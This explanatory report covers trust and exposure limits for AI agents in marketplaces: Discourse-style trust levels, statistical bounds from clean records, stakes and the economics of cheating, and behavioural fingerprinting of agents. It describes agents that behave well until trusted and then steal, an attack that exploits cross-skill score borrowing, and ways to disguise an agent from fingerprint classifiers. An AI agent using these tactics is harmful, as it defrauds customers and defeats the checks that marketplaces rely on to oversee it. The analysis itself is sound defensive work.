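Discourse, a program for running online forums, has detailed public trust rules. According to *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* (Atwood, 2018), they are meant to stop new users from accidentally harming themselves or others while they learn, and to give experienced users the powers to help moderate. Each forum can change most of the default settings below.

| Level | Main requirements | What changes |
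|---|---|---|
| 0, New | Open an account | At most 3 new topics, 10 replies and 2 links per post; no private messages or attachments |
| 1, Basic | Open 5 topics, read 30 posts, spend 10 minutes reading | The newcomer limits end |
| 2, Member | Visit on 15 days, open 20 topics, read 100 posts over 60 minutes, reply in 3 topics, give and receive a like | Can invite others into discussions; higher daily limits |
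| 3, Regular | In the last 100 days, visit on half the days, reply in 10 topics, view a quarter of new topics and posts, give 30 likes and receive 20 | Can rename and move topics, and hide newcomers' spam |
| 4, Leader | Staff promote the user by hand | Can edit any post and close any topic |

Discourse's documentation explains how the rules for level 3 discourage cheating. Likes must involve at least five different users and fall on at least seven days, so two friends cannot promote each other by trading likes. Activity in private messages does not count. Users do not qualify if moderators have confirmed more than five spam or abuse flags against them, or if staff have suspended them in the past six months.

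The software checks level 3 users once a day and demotes those whose activity falls below about 90% of the requirements. The lower threshold for demotion, together with a 14-day grace period after promotion, keeps borderline users from being promoted and demoted repeatedly. Discourse is changing the default requirements for level 3, and Atwood already advises most forums to adjust them because the attendance rule is often too strict.

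Some of these rules would work badly for agents. Users reach level 1 by reading, which an agent could easily imitate by keeping 30 posts on screen for ten minutes, but doing so would not make it any safer. Users also keep levels 1 and 2 no matter how long they are inactive, unless staff demote them. In an agent marketplace, an attacker who took over an abandoned agent would inherit its permissions.

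Attackers can also exploit the power that trusted members have over newcomers. On Discourse, one spam flag from a level 3 user immediately hides a new user's post, and flags from several such users can silence the newcomer. This saves moderators work, but in a marketplace a seller with several established identities could use the same power against new competitors.

Between 2023 and 2025, Discourse moved more than 30 settings from trust levels to groups. A forum can now let someone see shared drafts without giving them a leader's other powers. A marketplace could separate permissions the same way, so that an agent trusted to compare prices would not automatically receive customers' logins.

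### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each task with the same probability *p*, and each outcome is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. An agent with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

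*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good once *n* reaches about 30.

To set an exposure limit, the marketplace chooses the expected loss it will tolerate per task. If that is $1 and a failure loses the whole amount at risk, the limit is $1 divided by the upper bound, or roughly *n*/3 dollars.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on failure rate | Amount the record justifies |
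|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 |
| 10 | 26% | $4 |
| 30 | 10% | $10 |
| 100 | 3% | $34 |
| 300 | 1% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

The limit grows only in proportion to the agent's record of clean tasks. A purchasing agent authorised to spend $20,000, as in the example from Reid and colleagues, would need about 60,000 clean tasks. For sums of that size, a marketplace has to accept a larger expected loss or obtain some other protection.

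The bound leaves a margin for bad luck. A marketplace that initially considered every failure rate equally likely would estimate an average failure rate of 1 in 32 after 30 clean tasks, and could allow $32 instead of $10. But the margin does not protect the marketplace if the assumptions behind the calculation are wrong.

Progressive trust assumes that an agent's behaviour stays the same. An update can change that behaviour, and an attacker can behave well until the limit is high enough. Even an honest agent may fail more often when the work changes. Its record on $1 orders is little evidence of how it will handle $100 orders, which may involve different suppliers and more complicated terms.

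The tasks also need to be independent. An agent that repeats one customer's order 30 times may succeed or fail on all 30 for the same reason. If 300 tasks consist of ten such batches, they amount to ten independent tasks and justify about $4 instead of $100. An attacker can exploit this by having its other identities order the same easy job repeatedly.

The calculation also assumes that customers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*, and 300 apparently clean tasks justify $50. Credential theft is especially hard to notice because the thief may not use the credentials for months. A marketplace can delay counting a task until customers have had time to complain, but it will still miss thefts that nobody connects to the agent.

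A single failure lowers an agent's limit but doesn't reset it. With one failure in *n* tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the limit after 300 tasks drops from $100 to $63. This is a sensible response to an honest mistake but would be far too lenient towards theft, because a deliberate act shows what the agent's principal intends, and the agent's average on earlier tasks no longer predicts the next one.

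### One purchasing agent, four levels

Suppose a developer lists a new purchasing agent that orders materials for small firms, including the furniture shop. Payments pass through the marketplace, which accepts an expected loss of $1 per order and sets these limits.

| Level | Clean orders needed | Most it may spend on one order | Most it may have in open orders | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 | $10 | Public catalogues |
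| 2 | 30 | $10 | $100 | Can message approved suppliers |
| 3 | 300 | $100 | $1,000 | Customers' order histories |
| 4 | 3,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Logins to suppliers' order pages |

The limits on single orders follow from the clean-record calculation, but the limits on open orders don't, because the calculation treats failures as independent and a hostile agent could cheat on every open order at once. The marketplace has to decide separately how large a loss it could bear if that happened. It also has to judge the access in the last column by its own risks, since a stolen login can cost a customer much more than any order.

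At level 1, the agent buys single packs of screws and sandpaper. The marketplace counts an order only if the goods arrive as described, the customer makes no complaint, and the order is worth at least half the agent's current limit. The last condition stops an agent from qualifying for $100 orders by completing hundreds of trivial ones. No customer may account for more than a tenth of the orders that count. When the agent has 30 orders that count, the marketplace promotes it to level 2 and lets it spend up to $10 per order.

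The marketplace still has to extrapolate when it makes this promotion, because the record contains no $10 orders. It could extrapolate less by raising the limit continuously, reaching $20 after 60 clean orders and $50 after 150. Fixed levels are easier for customers to understand, but they give an attacker an obvious threshold to aim for.

The time customers need to notice a problem largely determines how fast the agent can progress. At every level, the agent can have at most 20 qualifying orders open at once. If each order closes after a day, 3,000 orders take at least 150 days. If the marketplace waits a week for complaints, they take at least 150 weeks, or nearly three years. A shorter complaint period lets honest agents advance faster, but the marketplace misses more failures.

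In this example, orders close in a day and the agent reaches level 4. After 3,199 clean orders, the agent pays $600 for hinges that never arrive. The marketplace immediately suspends the agent's spending, and customers change the passwords the agent could use. Investigators find that the agent confused an approved supplier with another firm of a similar name. One failure in 3,200 orders gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate, which justifies a limit of $675 an order. Level 4 allows $1,000, so the marketplace demotes the agent to level 3.

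The agent can return to level 4 once it has completed about 4,740 orders in total with no further failures, which would take another 11 weeks at 20 orders a day. If the investigation had found that the developer owned the firm that took the money, the marketplace should have banned the developer rather than just demoting the agent. Demotion can't retrieve order histories the agent has already copied.

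### Should trust earned on one task count for another?

A developer reference from Blockchain Commons gives trust a separate value in each context, so a person might trust one person at 0.8 for one purpose and someone else at 0.6 for another. This is difficult for a marketplace because it has a shorter record to judge from in each context. An agent with 300 clean tasks spread evenly over ten kinds of work has only 30 of each.

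In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) examine whether a marketplace should keep a separate score for each skill (here, a kind of task) and whether it can safely fill gaps with evidence from related skills. They analysed published results for 14 agents on the same 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps. The agents were built from different harnesses and now-old models such as GPT-4o.

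Different agents did best on different apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best single agent, a gain of 0.041. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

Even the larger gain is weak evidence, because Xia and Wang picked the best agent for each app and scored it on the same tasks. The gain could not have been negative, and luck probably accounts for some of it. When they divided the 168 tasks by difficulty, leaving about 9 to 12 results per agent and app, the gains rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. With about 48 results in the harder set, the gain nearly disappeared. They attribute the pattern to how strongly performance is correlated across apps, but luck also has a larger effect in smaller samples.

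Borrowing evidence between related skills can help when records are short. Suppose an agent has completed *n*₁ phone tasks with an average score of *s*₁, and *n*₂ note-taking tasks with an average of *s*₂. The marketplace gives each note-taking task a weight *w* and estimates the agent's ability at phone tasks as

(*n*₁*s*₁ + *wn*₂*s*₂)/(*n*₁ + *wn*₂).

Suppose an agent averages 0.5 on two phone tasks and 0.9 on 20 note-taking tasks. If each note-taking task counts one-tenth as much as a phone task, the agent's estimated phone ability is 0.7. In Xia and Wang's simulations of specialised agents with only one result for each skill, using results from other skills in this way reduced the average gap between the chosen agent's true ability and the best available from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit shrank as agents accumulated more results for the skill being estimated.

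The formula has a serious weakness when the agent has never done a phone task. In that case *n*₁ is zero, so any nonzero weight, however small, cancels out and the estimate equals *s*₂. A single perfect note-taking task therefore gives the agent a perfect estimate for phone tasks.

Xia and Wang demonstrated the attack by adding an imaginary agent to the AppWorld records, with a perfect score for note-taking and no ability at phone tasks. The two skills were closely correlated among the real agents, so borrowing between their scores seemed justified. The scoring system then chose the attacker for phone tasks, and the gap between the chosen agent and the best one rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. The attack also lowered the apparent benefit of keeping separate scores from 0.19 to −0.06 in the researchers' test, which could lead a marketplace to abandon them.

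Limiting how many note-taking tasks count does not help, because one is enough for the attack to work. Estimating the weight from the correlation between skills also fails, because the attacker chooses skills that really are correlated. Of the four defences tested, only a rule against borrowing evidence for an agent with no direct experience of the task stopped the attack. The attacker could get around this rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but then needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to outweigh the failure.

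The attacker in these results is incompetent, which makes the rule look stronger than it would against a hostile agent that does good work. Such an agent could complete one phone task honestly and would then have direct experience and, if its note-taking record were perfect, a perfect estimate. Xia and Wang also consider only tasks whose results a program can check, which excludes much of what customers might hire agents for, such as writing and translation.

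A marketplace can use related experience, such as an agent's note-taking record, to decide whether to offer the agent a trial phone task. But the clean-record calculation suggests it is safer to base the exposure limit for phone tasks only on phone tasks. With none completed, the limit is $1, however good the agent's other work. After one success, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate on them is still 95%, so the limit barely rises.

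Bad conduct in one kind of work should affect an agent's trust level in other kinds more than good conduct does. If an agent steals during a phone task, the marketplace should reduce its permissions for every kind of work, because the theft is evidence about the agent's principal. Failure at phone tasks, by contrast, may only show that the agent lacks that skill.

### Do trust levels reduce harm?

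There is only weak evidence that progressive trust levels work. Atwood calls Discourse's system a success but does not compare spam or abuse on forums with and without it. Xia and Wang test which agent a marketplace chooses but do not measure whether exposure limits reduce losses.

Lygizou and Kalles simulated a system where agents come and go and the quality of their work changes. In their model, each agent checks its own performance after a job and classifies itself as a bad provider if the result falls below a threshold. The model outperformed FIRE, an established trust model, when agents' performance changed. But Lygizou and Kalles did not test trust levels, and they assumed agents were honest, while a hostile agent would have no reason to report its own decline.

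The ClawHub campaign shows roughly what a newcomer limit might have achieved. If each new account could have listed only three skills, the number of new topics Discourse allows a new user, the 12 accounts in Antiy CERT's count could have published 36 malicious packages instead of 1,184. The attackers would have needed 395 accounts to publish them all.

That would not have been a real obstacle on ClawHub, because accounts there were not hard to get. Tran reports that lax verification on Moltbook made it easy to automate both creating agents and posting through them. A limit for each principal would be harder to evade, but the marketplace would have to know which accounts belong to the same principal.

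A marketplace could also cap the combined exposure of all newcomers, much as AgentValve does with its budget for first links of trust. The cap would hold however many identities an attacker created, but the attacker could use it up and keep honest newcomers out. To test whether such limits are worthwhile, a marketplace could randomly assign new agents different starting limits, then compare customers' losses and the number of honest newcomers who give up under each limit.

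## What stops an agent from behaving well until it is trusted?

An agent that plans to steal later looks just like an honest one until it steals, so a good record does not stop it. A marketplace can make the plan unprofitable by keeping the total an agent could steal at any moment below what it would lose by cheating. Requiring a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, increases that loss but also imposes a cost on honest agents. Raising limits slowly leads some cheats to reveal themselves early, but does not expose those willing to wait.

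### Why a clean record cannot reveal a planned theft

The 3/*n* bound on an agent's failure rate assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. An attacker waiting for a $1,000 order never fails on smaller orders and always fails on that one. It is as likely as a perfectly honest agent to complete 3,000 smaller orders without failing, so no one can tell the two apart from those records.

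Selecting agents by their records can raise the share of attackers. Suppose 1,000 newcomers include 500 reliable agents, 490 careless ones that fail 1% of tasks, and 10 patient attackers. The marketplace promotes agents that complete their first 300 tasks without a failure. All the reliable agents and attackers pass, but only about 24 of the careless agents do. The attackers' share rises from 1% of the newcomers to 1.9% of the promoted agents.

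The attacker also earns fees while it waits, and it can repeat the cycle if a marketplace lets it regain trust. Prost notes that TrustGuard, an earlier reputation system, was designed partly to counter "strategic oscillation", in which a participant alternates between building a good record and exploiting it.

### When cheating pays in the current period

Gatta and colleagues model reputation as capital that brings in business. An agent's reputation has a level, which is how well customers rate it, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Together they determine the volume *v*, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period. A high rating based on a few jobs attracts less volume than the same rating based on a long record.

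An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each unit of volume. If the marketplace requires a stake equal to a share *k*ₛ of the volume, the agent loses what that money could have earned elsewhere, a fraction *a* of the stake. It also pays a cost *c* for doing the work well. Its profit for the period is

*fv* − *ak*ₛ*v* − *c*.

A cheat takes a share θ of the volume, forfeits the stake and pays a cost *k*ᵣ to re-enter the market, which leaves

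(θ − *k*ₛ)*v* − *k*ᵣ.

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the extra profit from cheating. Since *c* is never negative, cheating must bring in more this period whenever

[θ − *f* − *k*ₛ(1 − *a*)]*v* − *k*ᵣ > 0.

Suppose, for example, that θ is 0.8, *f* is 0.05 and *k*ᵣ is 10. Without a stake, the condition is 0.75*v* > 10, so cheating pays above a volume of about 13. If the marketplace requires a stake of half the volume and *a* is 0.04, the bracket falls to 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.27, and cheating pays only above about 37. A stake of about 78% of the volume would reduce the bracket to zero, so cheating would not pay at any volume.

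These thresholds are slightly too high because they leave out *c*, the cost of honest work, which an agent may save by cheating. If *c* is 1 per period, cheating without a stake becomes profitable at 12 instead of 13.

The model also assumes that the marketplace detects every theft. Suppose it detects only half, and an agent that isn't caught keeps its stake and its identity. The expected loss from the stake falls to 0.25*v* and the expected re-entry cost to 5. With the 50% stake, cheating is then profitable above a volume of about 10, which is lower than the threshold with no stake and perfect detection.

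### When reputation disciplines and when it tempts

The current-period condition leaves out the future honest income that an agent gives up by cheating. A better reputation increases both that income and the amount the agent can steal. Gatta and colleagues show that either effect can be larger, so a more trusted agent may have a stronger incentive to cheat.

They derive an exact result for the limiting case in which reputation changes extremely slowly. An honest agent then keeps its current volume indefinitely, while a cheat falls to a newcomer's volume *v*₀ and stays there. Let β be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of income next period. Permanent honesty is worth

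(*f* − *ak*ₛ)*v*/(1 − β).

Cheating once and then working honestly as a newcomer is worth

(θ − *k*ₛ)*v* − *k*ᵣ + β(*f* − *ak*ₛ)*v*₀/(1 − β).

The table gives the volumes above which cheating pays, using the same illustrative numbers and a newcomer's volume of 1.

| Discount factor β | No stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (future income ignored) | 13 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 32 | Never |
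| 0.95 | Never | Never |

Each unit of volume is worth θ to a thief and *f*/(1 − β) to an agent that earns fees on it indefinitely. Without a stake, a growing reputation therefore makes theft more tempting if θ is larger than *f*/(1 − β), and honesty more attractive if θ is smaller.

In the example, θ is 16 times *f*, so a theft yields the same amount as 16 periods of fees. An agent that expects to lose its place in the market within a few periods has little reason to wait for those fees. Earning that amount honestly takes about two weeks if orders settle in a day, but more than a year if they settle in a month. A marketplace can strengthen the incentive to be honest by settling jobs quickly, so that agents hold less of their customers' money at once.

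Running costs weaken the incentive. If they consume four-fifths of the fee, theft takes as much as 80 periods of profit.

The limiting case overstates the deterrent where a cheat can rebuild its reputation quickly. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically. The results closely matched the exact formula when reputation moved 0.1% of the way towards its new value each period. As that rate rose towards 20%, the results diverged from the formula, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. The model has no random ratings or differences between customers, and Gatta and colleagues did not fit it to market data.

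### What happens when identities are cheap

The thresholds above depend on the re-entry cost of 10. If it were 0.1, an agent could steal 0.8 as a newcomer, pay 0.1 for another identity and repeat the theft every period. With β at 0.9 and no stake, this would be more profitable than honest work at any volume.

With β at 0.95, the pattern reverses. Cheating is more profitable than honesty only below a volume of 66, because an established agent has more to lose than it could gain from repeated small thefts. Low-volume agents therefore become the greater risk. A marketplace can prevent this by making re-entry cost more than a newcomer can gain by cheating, which without a stake means *k*ᵣ > (θ − *f*)*v*₀.

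For an attacker with a spare identity ready, *k*ᵣ is only what the spare cost to prepare.

### Should a thief keep its old record?

When an agent cheats, a marketplace can add a bad rating to its record, or cancel the record and make the agent start again. Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the value of future business at each reputation stays the same, cheating is more attractive when more of the record survives. Their numerical results show that making the agent start again usually reduces the number of cases in which cheating is profitable.

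A theft can reduce an agent's volume far less than a forced restart would. In the paper's numerical setup, volume is the square root of the product of level and maturity, both measured from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has 0.9 on both measures, and therefore a volume of 0.9. If each measure moves a tenth of the way towards its new value in one period, a theft lowers the level to 0.81 but does not reduce maturity, so the volume falls only to about 0.86. An agent forced to restart at 0.01 on both measures has a volume of 0.01.

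An average rating is therefore a poor way to punish theft, especially by an agent with thousands of good reviews. This is another reason for a marketplace to treat theft differently from an honest mistake.

### What stakes do to honest agents

In the example, a 50% stake costs an honest agent 0.02 per unit of volume, or two-fifths of its 0.05 fee. The cost depends on which asset the agent must deposit. Gatta and colleagues point out that stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, could otherwise earn money through lending. A marketplace could reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses.

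An expensive stake makes theft less profitable, but it can also weaken the incentive to be honest when *a* is greater than 1 − β. Suppose β is 0.97. Without a stake, each unit of volume is worth about 1.67 to an honest agent and 0.8 to a thief, a difference of 0.87. With the 50% stake, the values fall to 1.0 and 0.3, so honesty is still worth more, but only by 0.7. In the limiting case, Gatta and colleagues prove that if *a* is below *f*, raising the stake never makes cheating profitable for an agent that was better off honest. They leave open what happens when the cost of the stake exceeds the fee.

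Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. For agents that always behave honestly, Gatta and colleagues prove that the most profitable level of effort never rises when the required stake rises, and may fall. Good work earns an agent more business later, but each unit of that business is less profitable when the agent has to lock up money to accept it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Effort may also fall as an agent's rating improves, because further improvement attracts less extra business. A longer record has the opposite effect, since it makes a good rating more valuable.

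A marketplace also has to decide who receives a forfeited stake. Paying it to the customer who complains compensates a victim but rewards false complaints. In Prost's design for scientific publishing, participants stake reputation instead of money, and the system destroys whatever they lose. Destroying the stake removes the reward for accusing others, but a marketplace that did this with money would leave the victim uncompensated.

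Holding the customer's payment in escrow reduces θ directly. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, in which the customer deposits the payment and an evaluator decides whether to release it to the agent or return it to the customer. The evaluator must be honest and able to judge the work. Escrow also doesn't protect passwords or data that the agent needs for the job.

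### How rising stakes expose opportunists

Economists who study "starting small" ask whether slowly increasing trust can separate honest partners from those who will eventually cheat. In this theory, "stakes" are the amounts at risk in the relationship, not deposits. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model a principal, such as a manager, who chooses how much to entrust to an agent each period, at a level α between 0 and 1. If the agent cooperates, each of them earns α. If the agent betrays the principal, the agent receives α*x*, the principal loses money and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows *x*.

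With a discount factor δ, permanent cooperation at the full level is worth 1/(1 − δ), or about 10.5 in Hua and Watson's numerical examples, where δ is about 0.905. An agent whose *x* is below 10.5 can do better by cooperating forever, while one with a higher *x* will betray at some point. The principal wants that betrayal to happen while the level is low.

An opportunist that betrays now receives α*x*. If it waits one period, it receives α for cooperating and then δα′*x* for betraying at the new level α′. It is indifferent when

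α′/α = (*x* − 1)/(δ*x*).

The opportunist waits if the level rises faster than this, and has no reason to delay if the level never does. The table applies the formula with δ = 0.905.

| Gain from betrayal, *x* | Fastest growth per period at which the agent betrays at once | Periods to raise the level tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3% | 178 |
| 16 | 3.6% | 65 |
| 30 | 6.8% | 35 |

The 16 in the second row matches the ratio of θ to *f* in the earlier example. Agents with the most to gain from betrayal are the easiest to expose. Exposing agents that only slightly prefer betrayal to cooperation requires a very slow increase, which delays honest agents just as much.

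Hua and Watson prove that some cooperation is possible whatever the mix of agents, provided that some are the kind that can cooperate permanently and the principal can start with a low enough level of trust. If the principal could choose only between no trust and full trust, cooperation would be impossible when good agents were rare.

In the model, an opportunist never betrays just before its trust level rises by a factor of more than 1/δ (a 10.5% increase here), however large its gain. The purchasing agent's trust levels rise tenfold at each promotion, and moving from level 3 to level 4 takes 2,700 orders, or 135 days at 20 orders a day. An attacker that can steal ten times as much by waiting that long will wait unless it discounts the future by more than about 1.7% a day. These levels limit how much a patient attacker can steal early on, but they give it little reason to reveal itself.

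### Why a slow start is hard to maintain

A principal may abandon the slow schedule as soon as it appears to work. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, every opportunist betrays in the first period. An agent that cooperates in that period must therefore be good, so the principal would like to move straight to full trust. An opportunist that foresaw this would cooperate once, then betray the principal when fully trusted.

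Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that opportunists separate from good partners quickly in the most efficient arrangements, where partners keep to their plans, and more slowly when partners can renegotiate. A marketplace that publishes its limits and refuses exceptions can commit more easily than a single customer. It still has to resist pressure to promote promising agents early, particularly if a rival marketplace offers them higher limits.

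Hua and Watson's game also ends after a betrayal, whereas a cheat in an open marketplace may find new customers. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, study communities where people can leave a partner and start again with someone who knows nothing about their past, much as an agent can by taking a new name. Their later *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023) explains how slow starts can deter cheating even in such communities. A cheat is punished by having to repeat the low-payoff first stage with the next partner, much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's game.

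But each new pair would prefer to skip the slow start, as long as everyone else kept it. If every pair skipped it, cheats would no longer face a slow start with their next partner, and the deterrent would disappear. Kranton (1996) identifies the same problem in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describing the low initial payoff as a "bond" that new partners may agree to forgo.

Uncertainty about partners can solve the problem. Ghosh and Ray assume that some people are habitual cheats who care only about immediate gain. This gives a careful person a private reason to start with a small test, such as the "testing loans" that some lenders offer new clients. The test is worthwhile only if there are enough habitual cheats. Kranton likewise finds that partners stop wanting to skip the bond if they are unsure enough about how much the other values the future.

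Agent marketplaces contain attackers, so customers have a reason to test agents. But a customer who feels sure of an agent can bypass the marketplace's limits by giving it a password or paying it outside the platform. This gets the customer better service if they are right about the agent, but it also weakens the penalty that deters the agent from cheating others.

Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied the stakes each time. The design relies on some people being willing to cooperate if they expect the other player to. According to the paper, making the second round's stakes larger "but not too much larger" can increase cooperation. Hua and Watson also cite an experiment in which people with little information about their partners built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.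 Neither experiment tested software agents whose owner could run hundreds of copies.

### Capping the total at risk

Since a marketplace can't know how patient each agent is, the safest exposure limit is one at which even an attacker with no interest in future honest work would lose money by stealing. Such an attacker profits from a theft when (θ − *k*ₛ)*v* is greater than *k*ᵣ. In the example, the total at risk must stay below $12.50 without a stake, or about $33 with the 50% stake. If the only cost of re-entry is a $5 fee, the limit without a stake is $6.25. Someone who wants to cause damage regardless of profit may still attack, but the limit also caps the loss.

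Because *v* is the agent's whole volume, the limit has to apply to all its customers together. Suppose ten customers each entrust it with 5. Each may reason that stealing 5 would earn the agent only 3.75 more than honest work, while re-entry costs 10. But the agent can cheat all ten and pay to re-enter once, for an extra profit of 0.75 × 50 − 10 = 27.5. To keep the total below 12.5, each customer would have to entrust the agent with less than 1.25.

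Customers usually can't see what others have entrusted to the same agent, so the marketplace needs to keep a running total of the value at risk. It should add each job's value when the job opens and subtract it only after the customer has had time to discover a problem. An agent entrusted with 2 units a day looks safe on any one day, but if thefts take a week to notice, it can steal 14 units. AgentValve's reserved payment capacity works in a similar way.

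Deposits must also be measured against the total value of the jobs they secure. If a deposit worth half of one job also secures nine other jobs of equal size, it covers only 5% of the total. In the current-period calculation, this lowers the threshold from 37 to about 14.

The purchasing agent at level 4 can have up to $10,000 in open orders. With the example's values for θ and *f*, stealing that money would bring in $7,500 more than honest fees for the same period. The limit is too high unless the agent would lose at least that much in re-entry costs and future income. A 50% stake would reduce the required loss to $2,700.

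The total has to include access as well as payments. A login to an account holding $50,000 exposes $50,000, even if the agent needs it only for a $20 order. The private keys that the Bob P2P attacker sought gave access to whole wallets. If the exposure exceeds the limit, the marketplace can replace the login with permission for a single payment, or have the customer approve each payment.

The total may also need to cover several agents with the same owner. Suppose each identity costs 10 to replace. If the owner divides its business among ten agents and must replace each one separately, theft remains unprofitable as long as each agent stays below its own limit. But if one replacement can take over the business of all ten, the owner pays the re-entry cost once and steals ten times. A limit on the agents' combined exposure would prevent this if the marketplace knew who owned them.

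## How is a behavioural fingerprint taken, and how accurate is it?

An observer takes a behavioural fingerprint by recording sessions from known agents, turning each session into a set of measurements, and training a classifier to tell the agents apart. In tests on fixed lists of 6 to 24 models, the best methods identified the right model more than 90% of the time. They do much worse when an agent uses an unfamiliar harness or a model not on the list, and an open marketplace is likely to contain both. They can identify the model inside an agent, and sometimes its harness, but not the particular agent or its principal.

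### Recording and matching an agent's actions

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted browser agents, which click, scroll and type on websites as people do. They gave 14 models two sets of research questions to answer on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. A script in each page recorded every click, scroll, keypress and page change, timed to the millisecond.

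The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, called features. For example, if an agent clicks after 2, 6, 11 and 13 seconds, the gaps between its clicks are 4, 5 and 2 seconds, and their average of 3.7 seconds is one feature. Other features measure how much the gaps vary, how far down a page the agent scrolls, how widely it spreads its clicks across the screen, and how often it presses keys such as Enter instead of typing text. None of the features uses what the browser reports about itself, which an operator can fake.

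Each model attempted the same 1,050 tasks. Half of the tasks were used to train the classifiers, a quarter to choose their settings and a quarter to test them. Each task set had its own classifier. The most accurate type, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. Each tree tests a few conditions, such as whether the average gap exceeds four seconds, and the trees' combined results determine which model is most likely.

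Collecting the sessions for enrolment took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models reached through paid services. Training a classifier on one task set took about three seconds.

The researchers report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two rates. Suppose 75 sessions come from one model, and the classifier attributes 80 sessions to that model, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/75, or 80%. The F1 score is

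2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here is 77%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the models, with each model counting equally.

The study's headline result of "up to 96% F1" is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The paper's list of contributions calls it a macro-F1, but the detailed results give a macro-F1 between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set. That is still about ten times better than guessing among 14 models. Scores varied widely between models, ranging from 45% for GLM-4.6V-Flash to 93% for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of shopping tasks.

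The classifier also needs many recorded events to be accurate. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. A hostile agent that needs only a few actions to steal something could finish before the classifier has enough data to classify it reliably.

### Timing, actions and the harness

The classifier relied mostly on timing. Its most influential features included how much the gaps between actions varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the first action. When Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random delays between actions, accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy largely recovered when they retrained the classifier on delayed sessions, because it then relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and which keys they pressed.

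Another disguise had a similar effect. The researchers told four models to browse in the same way, running one short search and then going through each result in order. Macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but rose to 0.96 after retraining. A marketplace could therefore identify models using either disguise, but only if it knew about the disguise and could collect labelled sessions that used it.

Timing might reflect the server that runs a model as well as the model. To check, the researchers ran three models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on runs from one program and tested on runs from the other reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84 with all features, and about 0.70 to 0.73 with actions alone. They did not vary the hardware or the server's location, which a seller could easily change.

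Changing the harness reduced accuracy far more. The researchers repeated the experiment on six of the models with a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page's code as well as screenshots. The first harness, Midscene.js, provides only screenshots. The table shows these results alongside those for unfamiliar tasks and sites.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | Macro-F1 | Random guessing |
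|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | Same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| One harness | Other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |
| One task set | Other task set, same site | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Both task sets on a site | Either task set | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| One site | Other site | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |

A harness determines which actions a model can take and what it sees before choosing one, so the fingerprint describes the model and harness together. Pooling sessions from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but that works only for harnesses the observer has already enrolled. On a marketplace, the seller chooses the harness and may have written it.

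The results for one model suggest that some fingerprints are less stable than they look. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of Wikipedia questions, it identified Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 score of 91% on one set and 97% on the other. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other, the score was below 2%. The classifier may have learned the conditions of those runs, such as how busy the server was, instead of a lasting trait of the model. The study does not test this explanation.

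### Giving the agent a test

Passive fingerprinting means observing an agent while it does its ordinary work, as in the browser study. Active fingerprinting means giving the agent tasks chosen to reveal differences between models. The active method needs fewer sessions, but the observer must be able to give the agent instructions, and the agent's operator may recognise the test.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, developed an active method called LIDAR for coding agents. It checks whether a service that supplies a model is really running the one it advertises. The agent completes three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

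- In the verification task, the agent fixes a bug. Only one version tells it to run the tests before finishing.
- In the recovery task, the agent runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- In the conflict task, the agent changes how a program handles usernames. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the user's instructions.

Two agents can produce the same correct program in different ways. For example, only one might check its work after the last edit, or one might investigate the temporary error while the other just tries again. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 features that describe such choices. It ignores response times, so moving a model to a faster server should not by itself change the fingerprint.

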